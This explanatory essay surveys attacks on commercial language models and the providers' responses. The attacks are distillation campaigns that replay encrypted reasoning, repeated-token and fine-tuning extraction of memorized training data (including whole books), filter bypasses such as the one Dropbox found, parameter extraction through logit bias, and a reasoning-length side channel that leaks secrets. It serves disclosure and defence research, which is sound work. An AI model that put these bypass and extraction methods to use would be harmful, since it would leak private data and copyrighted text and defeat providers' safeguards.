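OpenAI reported a similar campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026. According to the timeline in the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began at a low volume on July 1. On July 24 and 25, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern. OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and stopped it by July 28.

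The main weakness in these accounts is that outsiders can't check them. Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies that had seen the same actors. OpenAI said a core group of its attackers were people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* added that OpenAI did not reveal how often the extraction succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Two competing companies described similar large networks of fraudulent accounts, so it is easier to believe that such networks exist than to accept any claim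 about who ran them.

Both companies present distillation mainly as a safety problem, but they also have commercial reasons to object to it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, argues that a copied model can acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. OpenAI tested part of this claim by training two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. It trained one student on the stronger model's exact reasoning, and the other on only the summaries and other material available to an ordinary user.

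Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reported that the student that saw the exact reasoning usually performed better at first. After further training, it was ahead only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and with less, the other student did better. The experiment gives some support for hiding the reasoning, but also suggests that a competitor can learn a great deal from what OpenAI shows every customer.

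Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema* raised a different objection, pointing out that OpenAI built its own models partly from other people's publicly available work and still faces lawsuits over it. The article also noted that the cases differ, since OpenAI accuses its attackers of coordinating thousands of accounts to get at material that the service deliberately withheld. The objection weakens the claim that OpenAI is defending a general principle about copying more than it weakens the claim that OpenAI needs some way to stop these networks.

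### Telling a researcher from a thief

Providers can rarely tell from a single prompt who sent it. In one example from Anthropic's investigation, a prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide "complete and transparent reasoning". Thousands of honest customers might write something similar, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

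However, repeated requests are a poor way to identify thieves, because researchers' experiments are repetitive too. Ahmed and colleagues had to send GPT-4.1 more than 5,000 versions of one request before it complied. The provider sees only a customer trying thousands of times to get past a refusal.

Counting each account's requests can flag a researcher while missing an attacker who uses many accounts. OpenAI's 16,000 suspicious requests came from more than 4,000 users, an average of fewer than four per user over two days. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Moonshot had sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, or between five and six per account per day. A limit low enough to stop those accounts would also stop most ordinary customers, and a researcher working openly from one account would exceed it within minutes.

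Connections between accounts are better evidence. Anthropic noticed that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. A lone researcher would show none of these signs, so a provider that looked for them could avoid flagging most researchers. A university team that shares a credit card and runs the same script from five accounts might still look suspicious.

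The technique doesn't separate the two groups either. Some operators in the July campaign copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it. Panfilov and colleagues exploited the same weakness in research they did in early July, at about the time OpenAI first saw the campaign. The clearest difference is that the researchers then told the providers about their attacks, which OpenAI confirmed were real. A provider that bans an account at the first suspicious request never finds out whether the account's owner was going to report the flaw.

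### What a rule can do

Rules can deter people who have something to lose, such as university researchers, who publish under their own names, need continued access to the models and may have to satisfy an ethics board. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, for example, came from a team that the terms deterred.

Rules also give a provider grounds to close an account without proving that the customer caused harm. Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* reported in early 2025 that OpenAI and Microsoft were already banning accounts they suspected of distillation. A written prohibition can also support a claim for breach of contract, although a court might not enforce it, and the provider must first find a defendant within the court's jurisdiction.

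The October 2026 changes extend this approach to intermediaries. Services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models will need its permission in advance, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). A rule makes sense here because a legitimate intermediary has a name, a business and customers to protect, even if OpenAI can't identify the people behind it. However, a reseller that runs on fraudulent accounts is unlikely to ask for permission.

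Anonymous and foreign attackers have much less to fear. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, so the campaigns it described broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms, but the operators bought access through resellers. OpenAI had forbidden reverse engineering and the use of its outputs to build competing models long before July 2026, but those clauses did not make its models any harder to attack. In OpenAI's own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, after the company had strengthened its defenses with further model training, classifiers and API protections.

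OpenAI stopped the July campaign by similar means. It banned or restricted accounts, tightened its signup controls and closed off a way to replay another user's encrypted reasoning. It announced the explicit rule against extracting protected reasoning almost three months later.

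## Does blocking a prompt fix a model that has memorized its training data?

Dropbox uses OpenAI's models in its products, so its security engineers had a practical reason to check how well OpenAI had dealt with the repeated-word attack. In April 2023, three months before Milad Nasr discovered the attack, they had noticed that long runs of repeated characters could make ChatGPT ignore its instructions and write something unrelated. They assumed ChatGPT had made these answers up, but recognized the same behaviour when the attack became public in November.

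### What OpenAI's filter missed

*Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports that on January 4, 2024, OpenAI's API refused a prompt that repeated a single token many times, as the published attack did. But the filter let through prompts that repeated a string of two tokens. On January 8, GPT-3.5 answered one of these with text from the online manual of a small programming tool. The next day, GPT-4 answered another with twelve verses of Genesis.

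Both results were surprising because the original attack had not worked on GPT-4 and had needed single-token words. Anyone designing a filter from the published research therefore had some reason to think that longer strings were harmless.

The evidence that this text was memorized is good but not perfect. Four sentences nearly matched the programming manual, with 11 to 43 matching tokens each. None reaches the 50 tokens that Nasr's team required, but together they have more than 100 matching tokens from one page, which is hard to explain by chance. The Genesis passage closely followed a 2016 edition of one English translation. The engineers could not always reproduce it, and asking GPT-4 to quote the known translations of a verse did not produce the same wording. Still, the Bible must be among the most heavily duplicated texts on the web. The result proves that the filter had a gap, but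 it is weak evidence of whether an attacker could have used that gap to get private data.

Dropbox reported its two findings on January 24. OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication and soon confirmed that both findings were extraction vulnerabilities. By January 29, it had widened the filter to block repeated strings of several tokens. It allowed Dropbox to publish on March 19, before the 90 days were over.

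A related request still reached the model. A short prompt can ask for endless repetition without containing any, so a filter that looks for repetition in the prompt can't detect it. One such request had kept GPT-4 running for more than ten minutes. OpenAI added a time limit for long requests but did not confirm that the behavior was a bug.

OpenAI had now patched two exploits of the same vulnerability. The second patch took only five days, but neither patch changed what the models had memorized. A patch can also depend heavily on the example in the report. The first filter blocked what the researchers had demonstrated, and Dropbox got past it with a slightly different string.

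### An attack with nothing to filter

The second attack in the 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service instead of repetition. The researchers reversed some of the models' alignment training by fine-tuning them on 1,000 examples of plain text continuation, which cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. They then gave the fine-tuned models random snippets of Wikipedia and checked the output against their nine-terabyte index.

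They tried one set of examples made up of ordinary documents from The Pile and another made up of passages that the repeated-word attack had already extracted from ChatGPT. The table gives the share of answers that contained at least 50 tokens of memorized text.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | After fine-tuning on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
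| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

The researchers did not count any text that appeared in the fine-tuning examples, because the models might have been repeating what they had just been taught. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) also stresses that the test concerns text the model memorized in earlier training, which fine-tuning only makes easier to extract.

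The LLaMA row suggests that the figures for OpenAI's models may be too low. Meta also released the version of LLaMA 2 from before alignment training, and 9.64% of its answers contained memorized text. After fine-tuning, the chat version produced memorized text less than half as often. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, they hold memorized text that this attack did not extract.

Fine-tuning also let the researchers choose which document the model continued, while the repeated-word attack gave them no control over which text came out. The fine-tuned model correctly produced the next 50 tokens for over 75% of passages that the researchers already knew ChatGPT had memorized. For excerpts from published books, the rate was about 4%. That is a minimum for books in the training data, because some excerpts may have come from books OpenAI didn't use, and nobody outside the company knows which. A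 fine-tuned GPT-4 also reconstructed parts of several *New York Times* articles.

A filter for repeated tokens would not catch this attack, since the prompts look like ordinary text. The researchers thought OpenAI would find it harder to patch without significant changes to its fine-tuning service.

### How near-copies get past an output filter

Training data can also leak past an output filter, even though the filter doesn't depend on the prompt and so should work better than blocking prompts. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) tested the best possible version of this defense, a filter that prevents a model from ever outputting an exact copy of its training data. Prompts that asked for the text in a slightly altered style got around the filter, and in some cases the original prompts still worked unchanged.

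A filter that blocks every run of 50 tokens matching the training data can still let through an answer that is 98% copied. If the model changes every 50th token, no copied run is longer than 49 tokens and the filter never triggers. A reader would hardly notice the changes, and a phone number within a copied run would come through intact.

Near-copies of training data are common. *Retracing the Past* (2025) tested attacks on open models that had gone through alignment training. Earlier attacks recovered exact 50-token passages about 1.4% of the time or less, while a newer one that combines unusual prompts with fine-tuning did so 2.8% to 6.0% of the time. Counting passages with a few mismatched tokens raised the newer attack's success rate on a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model to between 17.2% and 18.8%. A filter for exact copies would have missed most of those passages.

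Tests for memorization often miss near-verbatim copies, just as exact-match filters do. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), most studies count only exact matches. A provider that checks an exact-match filter with an exact-match test will get a perfect score, however much near-verbatim training data the model still leaks.

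The provider could loosen the filter's definition of a match to catch more near-copies, but the filter would then also block more legitimate answers, such as quotations, standard contract clauses and common code snippets. No setting avoids both errors, because a short near-copy can be an infringement in one answer and a coincidence in another.

### Repairing the drift

Filters do not change the model itself. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues examined the internals of open models to find out why repetition disrupts their output, and then changed the part responsible.

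The explanation starts with attention, the process that sets how much weight a model gives each earlier token when it interprets the current one. Language models usually give a very large share of their attention to the first token, even when that token means little. Researchers call this an attention sink. It seems to absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere, and it helps the model write fluently.

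The sink forms when the model's first attention layer marks the first token and a few neurons in an early layer respond with very large values, which draw attention in all the later layers. In LLaMA 2, much of the first layer attends to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and the layer identifies it by this difference. A token in the middle of a long run of identical tokens is in nearly the same position, because almost everything before it is the same as itself. The layer marks it as a first token too, and the same neurons respond. When this happens to hundreds of tokens, the model strays from its task.

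The researchers also proved that when a fixed set of opening tokens is followed by more and more repeats of a single token, the model's internal representation of the last repeat converges to its representation of that token alone. This happens because the opening tokens receive a shrinking share of the model's attention. If a model divided its attention equally among all tokens, ten opening tokens would receive only 1% of it when followed by 990 repeats. In experiments, the number of repeats needed to create a false sink ranged from 450 for LLaMA 1 to 4,000 for a small Llama 3 model.

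This explanation fits the earlier finding that a long run of one token comes to resemble the marker at the start of a document, and it supplies the missing mechanism. It also led the researchers to a new attack. They found that the first layer treats tokens within certain groups alike, so a sequence of *different* tokens from one group can also create false sinks. A filter that looks for repetition would not detect such a sequence. However, the researchers developed this attack with full access to open models and did not measure how often it makes a model recite training data.

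Their repair holds the responsible neuron at its normal value for every token after the first. In their published examples, the repaired model kept repeating the word as instructed. The repair hardly affected other abilities, changing scores on five standard tests of three models by between −1.83 and +0.97 points. It also works against the attack that uses different tokens, because it acts on the sink neuron instead of the prompt.

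The repair therefore targets the drifting but leaves the parameters that store memorized passages unchanged, since it alters only how the model handles one neuron's output. Yona and colleagues say they don't know how a false sink leads to leaked training data. Their main example of a leak, from the open model Pythia, paraphrases a web page about 3D printing instead of copying it. They also acknowledge that the repair doesn't completely stop the drifting, because the convergence they proved follows from the basic design of these models. Even a repair that did would not have stopped the fine-tuning attack, which never made the model drift.

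### Whole books from commercial models

The early attacks recovered mostly short passages from models that are now old. Later studies also extracted training data from newer models, sometimes in much larger amounts.

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models by giving each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word. The table shows their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

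| Model | Complied with the opening request | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After 258 altered versions | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At once | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | At once | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | After 5,179 altered versions | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

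The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking, because they used different settings for each model. Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, the last two of which are out of copyright in the United States. GPT-4.1's 4.0% reflects its safeguards more than how much it memorized. The model sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier, and the researchers recovered more text when they started again at each chapter.

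Google had an output filter. At first, Gemini sometimes stopped returning text and pointed to documentation about reciting copyrighted material. The researchers reduced these interruptions by changing the model's settings and rewording their request.

They also tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it. All four failed to continue it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains that such comparisons matter because a model can sometimes reproduce text it never saw, if the text is predictable enough. A match alone therefore does not prove memorization. One novel is a small control group, but nobody can predict 6,000 words of a novel in a row, so predictability is a much stronger objection to short matches than to long ones.

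Three of the four companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, acknowledged the researchers' report. By November 29, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product. Companies routinely retire old models, so the withdrawal may be unrelated to the disclosure. Withdrawing a model stops customers from extracting the books it memorized, but it doesn't show whether the next model has memorized them too.

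In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, a task that a company might choose for a writing assistant. When given summaries of other books, without any passages to continue, the models reproduced up to about 90% of some of those books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors.

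The 90% figure needs some care because the researchers requested each excerpt 100 times, combined the results, and counted any match of five words or more. Five-word matches often occur by chance, although control tests with unrelated books put the level of chance matches well below the reported results. In the tests across authors, the matches covered 48.54% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or a little under 3% of the text, were in passages of 50 words or more. The share was far higher for a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words.

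The study's best evidence comes from comparing different fine-tuning texts. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the original training data, led the model to reproduce Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami did. After fine-tuning on recent machine-written stories, the model reproduced almost no long passages. The researchers infer that fine-tuning on familiar text restores a model's access to what it has already memorized, though they made this comparison on only one book.

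Researchers could directly compare Llama 3.1 405B before and after alignment training because Meta released both versions. The earlier version reproduced large parts of the test books. The aligned version reproduced almost none of the text, but fine-tuning it on Murakami restored most of the earlier version's ability to do so. For this model at least, alignment training hid the memorized text but removed little or none of it.

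The problem also affects code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions almost word for word.

### What it would take to remove the text

Fixing the memorization itself requires either preventing the model from memorizing a passage or removing the passage from the model afterwards. Each of the three main approaches has a serious drawback.

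**Removing duplicates.** *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that models memorize more as they get larger and as a passage appears more often in the training data. Deleting repeated copies before training is therefore sensible, and it takes little effort, but the comparison of the two Pythia models showed that it can fail to reduce extraction. One difficulty is that copies are rarely identical. The same article appears on many websites with different headlines, menus and advertisements, and a famous paragraph appears in thousands of otherwise different essays.

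For books, leaving the source out of the training data may matter more than removing duplicates. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the passages they had extracted. About 61% of the passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, were in neither collection. Yet 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of pirated books. The researchers call this evidence circumstantial, but it suggests that the models learned the books from complete copies. A developer that leaves out those copies loses a large amount of well-written prose. Buying a licence for them would not stop the model from reproducing them.

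**Unlearning** changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a particular text. The reliable way to do this is to retrain the model without that text, which costs about as much as training a new one. Cheaper methods adjust the existing parameters, and researchers continue to propose new ones, such as the one in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026).

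It is hard to tell whether such a method has worked. The aligned version of Llama 3.1 would have passed any simple test for memorized books, even though it still had them memorized. A provider that claims to have removed a novel should therefore at least fine-tune the model on some other novel and check that it doesn't reproduce the first one. Even if the model passes, a different attack might succeed. The provider must also know what to remove. That is feasible for one author's books after a complaint, but hardly for all of ChatGPT's memorized passages, of which there may have been hundreds of millions.

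**Differential privacy.** This is the only one of the three approaches that comes with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets of training data *D* and *D′* that differ in one item, and for any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Adding or removing one training item can make any outcome only slightly more likely. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. Developers achieve this by limiting how much any one item can change the parameters during training and adding random noise to each change.

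Suppose ε is 2 and δ is small enough to ignore. Since *e*² is about 7.4, a model trained on a document containing someone's phone number can be at most 7.4 times as likely to output the number as a model trained without the document. If the second model outputs the number once in a billion attempts, the first would output it at most 7.4 times. No prompt, filter bypass or fine-tuning on other data can break this limit, because it applies to the parameters themselves.

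But the guarantee covers only one item at a time. If the phone number appears in three items, the limit becomes *e*⁶, or about 400 times. With ten copies, it is nearly 500 million times, which is effectively no protection. Differential privacy is therefore much better suited to a private email that appears once than to a bestseller that appears in many places, and it works much better after a developer has removed duplicates.

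*VaultGemma* (2025) presents an open Google model with one billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start on the same mixture of data as Google's Gemma 2 models. Its developers warn against applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which takes less computation and protects the fine-tuning data but leaves the much larger pretraining data exposed.

VaultGemma's developers acknowledge that it is less capable than models without this protection. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the percentage of factual claims in models' answers that were correct. On questions about AI, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, and Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size averaged 51.9%. On science, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% and Gemma 3 averaged 50.4%, while GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, averaged 39.1%. Gemma 3 belongs to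 a newer generation than the models whose training data VaultGemma shares, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap. But a company that sells a chatbot would find it hard to accept even half of that loss, and VaultGemma is far smaller than the models such companies sell.

### The case for filters

Given these costs, a provider that installs a filter may still be acting responsibly. OpenAI took five days to close the gap that Dropbox reported. Pretraining a new model would have taken months, during which any customer could have used the attack. A filter is also easy to reverse if it blocks too much, while failed unlearning may damage the model in ways that nobody notices for some time.

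Safeguards also work well when users aren't trying to defeat them. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced no passage longer than 26 words from any of the 81 books in the study by Liu and colleagues. Most authors have more to fear from a model that reproduces their chapters for anyone who asks than from a researcher who has to fine-tune it first. Ahmed and colleagues concede that there are easier ways to pirate a book than spending over $100 to extract it from Claude. This argument doesn't apply to private data, because a leaked phone number may not be available anywhere else.

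A safeguard makes extraction harder for a determined attacker. The altered requests that GPT-4.1 refused cost the researchers little money, but thousands of nearly identical requests stand out, and a provider watching for them has more time to react.

Several safeguards together can be stronger than any one of them. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks pass both. The book experiments provide some evidence that combining safeguards helps. Fine-tuning overcame Gemini's training to refuse, but Google's output filter still lowered some of its scores. However, safeguards often make related mistakes. A near-copy that gets past one exact-match filter will get past another, so adding more filters of the same kind achieves little.

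No improvement to a filter helps once someone else has a copy of the model. Anyone can download an open model such as Llama or DeepSeek and run it without a filter. If a thief copied the parameters of a closed model, the copy would contain the memorized text too.

All this supports using filters while working on something better. It doesn't support telling customers, or a court, that the problem is solved.

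### Does the model contain a copy?

According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of what they learn from. OpenAI tells users much the same on its help page. Google similarly claimed that the model itself contains no copy of the training data. How useful a filter is depends on whether these claims are legally correct, and in November 2025 an English court and a German court reached different answers a week apart.

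The English case was *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, about the image model Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. The High Court therefore had to decide whether the model itself was an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The court held that it was not, because the model's parameters do not store the photographs, even though training on the photographs shaped them.

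In the German case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a society that manages songwriters' rights sued over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich court reasoned that a model that can do this must contain the lyrics in some form, and held that this memorized form can itself be an infringing copy.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, and the evidence was very different. The English court found that an image model did not store the works, while the German court saw lyrics that had been extracted from a text model. Memorization also varies from passage to passage, so the same model may contain a copy of one book and nothing recognizable of another. Extraction research can help a court determine which works a model has memorized.

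If only the output counts as a copy, a provider that reliably blocks it may have done enough. If the memorized text inside the model also counts, the provider can infringe copyright even when a filter keeps every copied sentence from customers. The provider would then need a license, a successful defense such as fair use in the United States, or a model without the text.

American courts have so far focused on training and outputs. Liu and colleagues argue that the recent fair use rulings depended partly on how well the companies' safeguards prevented copying, and that their own results undermine this premise. A company could reply that its ordinary customers don't fine-tune a model on Murakami to read Atwood. That reply is stronger if the legal test is how people normally use the product than if it is what the company has stored.

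## What happens when providers change the product instead of the rules?

Memorized text is hard to remove because no single part of a model holds it. Other secrets leak through the API around the model, which a provider can change within weeks. OpenAI and Google did so in 2024, after researchers showed that customers could calculate some of a model's parameters. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic changed how they handle encrypted reasoning.

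### Why scores reveal a model's width

The 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues uses a model's last step, which turns an internal list of *h* numbers, here called *g*, into *z*, the list of token scores:

*z* = **W** · *g*

The prompt changes *g*, but **W** is the same for every prompt. Because the width, *h*, is much smaller than the vocabulary (about 100,000 tokens in GPT-4), the scores can't vary independently.

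For example, an attacker sends three prompts to a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. The attacker sees the three columns of scores, but not **W** or *g*.

| Token | Row of **W** | Scores for prompt 1, *g* = (1, 2) | Scores for prompt 2, *g* = (3, 1) | Scores for prompt 3, *g* = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
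| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |

In every row, the third score equals twice the first plus the second. Because *g* has only two numbers, any further prompt must also produce a mixture of the first two lists. The attacker therefore finds only two independent lists and concludes that the width is two. If the width were three, a third random prompt would almost certainly have produced a list that isn't a mixture of the first two.

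For a real model, the attacker collects *n* lists of scores and makes them the columns of a matrix **Q**. This matrix equals **W** · **H**, where the columns of **H** are the unseen lists *g*. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent columns it has. The rank of **Q** can't exceed *h*, and it normally equals *h* once the attacker has more than *h* lists.

The lists also reveal most of **W**. In the toy case, the first two columns of scores form a matrix that equals **W** multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix **G**. More queries can't identify **G**, because a model with **W** · **G** in place of **W**, and *g* adjusted to compensate, would give the same scores.

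Computers round their numbers, so no list is an exact mixture of the others. The researchers therefore measured how much the lists varied in each independent direction (the singular values of **Q**) and looked for the steepest drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. On GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757, although the official width is 768. They checked and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

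### Rebuilding the scores

No commercial API returned a score for every token. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also offered a setting called logit bias, which let customers add a number to the scores of tokens they chose. Together, these features allowed an attacker to work out the score of any token.

A token's log probability is its score minus a term that is the same for every token, so the gap between two log probabilities equals the gap between the two scores. After the toy model's first prompt, token D has the highest score, 4, and token E has the lowest, −1. Suppose the API shows only the top two tokens. The attacker adds a bias of 10 to E, which raises its score to 9, and the API now returns E and D, with E's log probability 5 higher than D's. Subtracting the bias gives −5, which is E's true score relative to D's. Repeating this for the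 other tokens gives every score relative to D's.

OpenAI's API returned scores for five tokens, so each query could compare four tokens with a reference token. At that rate, a complete list of scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. Finding only the width takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs scores for only slightly more than *h* tokens from each prompt.

### What the researchers took and what they kept secret

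| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, chat version | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct, and that the parameters recovered from ada and babbage nearly matched the real ones. The abstract's estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo applies to the version that continues text, and the estimate for the chat version is four times as high. The paper states in one place that the full attack worked on all five models, but according to the notes on its results, the researchers skipped the last three to protect their parameters.

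OpenAI gave its approval before the researchers extracted any parameters. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, but the researchers tested only commercial models for which they could get permission in advance. All five models they tested were OpenAI's, even though only one of the researchers worked there and most worked at Google DeepMind.

The researchers withheld the widths of the GPT-3.5-turbo models at OpenAI's request. They published the widths of the other three models because OpenAI had already retired those models. They deleted all the data from the attack.

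Withholding the numbers didn't keep the method secret. Carlini and colleagues note that Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same vulnerability at about the same time, and infer that malicious attackers would probably have found it too.

The theft itself did little damage. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. They also saw no obvious way to extract the next one, because the calculations deeper in a model are not simple multiplications. They wanted to prove that an outsider could take at least some exact parameters from a commercial model, which most experts, including themselves, had thought impractical.

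### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues first thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it. In October 2023 they realized it would work on commercial APIs, and in December they notified the providers. They also told several companies whose products were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, and the researchers then published.

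Both companies limited customers' use of logit bias and log probabilities in the same query. This made the attack more expensive but still possible, because an attacker can work out scores without log probabilities by raising a token's bias until the model picks that token. In the toy case, the model picks E over D once E's bias passes 5, which again reveals the gap between their scores.

The best method of this kind needs 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the API also returns log probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimate that having both features makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct without the combination would therefore cost roughly $2,000 instead of $200, and a rival company could easily afford the higher amount.

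Even an API with much stricter limits would leak information about other tokens' probabilities. Suppose it shows only the most likely token's probability and only lets customers lower a token's score by 1. If the most likely token has a probability of 50% and another token has 1%, lowering the second token's score raises the first token's probability to about 50.3%. A customer can calculate the second token's probability from that increase.

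Removing logit bias altogether would have eliminated the vulnerability this attack exploited. Anthropic had never offered the setting, so its models were not vulnerable to it. But developers use logit bias to make answers fit a fixed format or to imitate some effects of fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses while preventing the attack.

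A provider could also change the model by adding an extra layer at the end, but that layer would be very large. It could instead disguise the model's width by adding fake dimensions filled with random noise, so that an attacker would get the wrong width without knowing it. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide in this way.

OpenAI and Google chose a less restrictive measure that left each feature available on its own. Honest users could no longer combine the two, a loss that matters most to auditors. Suppose an auditor wants to know how likely a model is to complete someone's phone number. She gives it the first digits and looks for the probability of the true next token, which may not be among the five most likely. If she could use both features together, she could push that token into the top five, read its log probability and correct for the bias, just as the attacker does.

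Without the combination, she may have to generate many answers and count how often the true number appears. If the model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, she needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. So the restriction that makes parameters expensive to steal also makes rare privacy leaks expensive to measure.

Other API features still reveal information. Carlini and colleagues warned that settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words might also leak scores. In a later experiment described by Panfilov and colleagues, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) sent 10,000 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini and trained a second model to guess GPT-5.4 mini's hidden reasoning from its answers and published summaries. The guesses were only approximate, but they were useful for distillation. A small open model trained on them scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared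 with 68.4% for one trained on the answers alone.

### Green's two findings

In 2024, OpenAI sent warnings to users who tried to read o1's hidden reasoning. By 2026, its API was sending customers the models' reasoning in encrypted blocks. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, noticed a similar design at Anthropic when he was setting up an AI agent and got an error message about a signature on the model's "thinking".

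*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) describes the experiments that followed. When Green altered a block of encrypted text, the API returned an error. But OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted an unaltered block in a different conversation and from a different account. If each account had its own key, a block from one account would have been unreadable in another, so Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers.

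Green then had to show that the models read the replayed blocks. Replaying a block usually had no visible effect. But in one test, a model reasoned about a social security number in one account, and GPT-5.5 produced the same number unprompted when Green replayed the block in another account. He couldn't turn this into a reliable attack. If he had told the model in the first conversation to keep the data secret, it mostly kept it secret after the replay too.

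Green's second finding was that the amount of reasoning a model does can reveal a secret, without any decryption. He gave a model a secret made of ones and zeros and told it never to reveal them. Then, posing as a user, he asked it to do a short calculation if a certain digit was 0 and a very long one if it was 1, and to give the same visible answer either way. He tested this on an eight-digit secret, with ten trials per digit. The time the model took to answer gave a similar signal, so the method should work even through a chat window.

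Better encryption would not fix the second problem, because the leak comes from how long the model works. A provider could make the model check whether to reason about a secret, but Green points out that this check may itself require reasoning.

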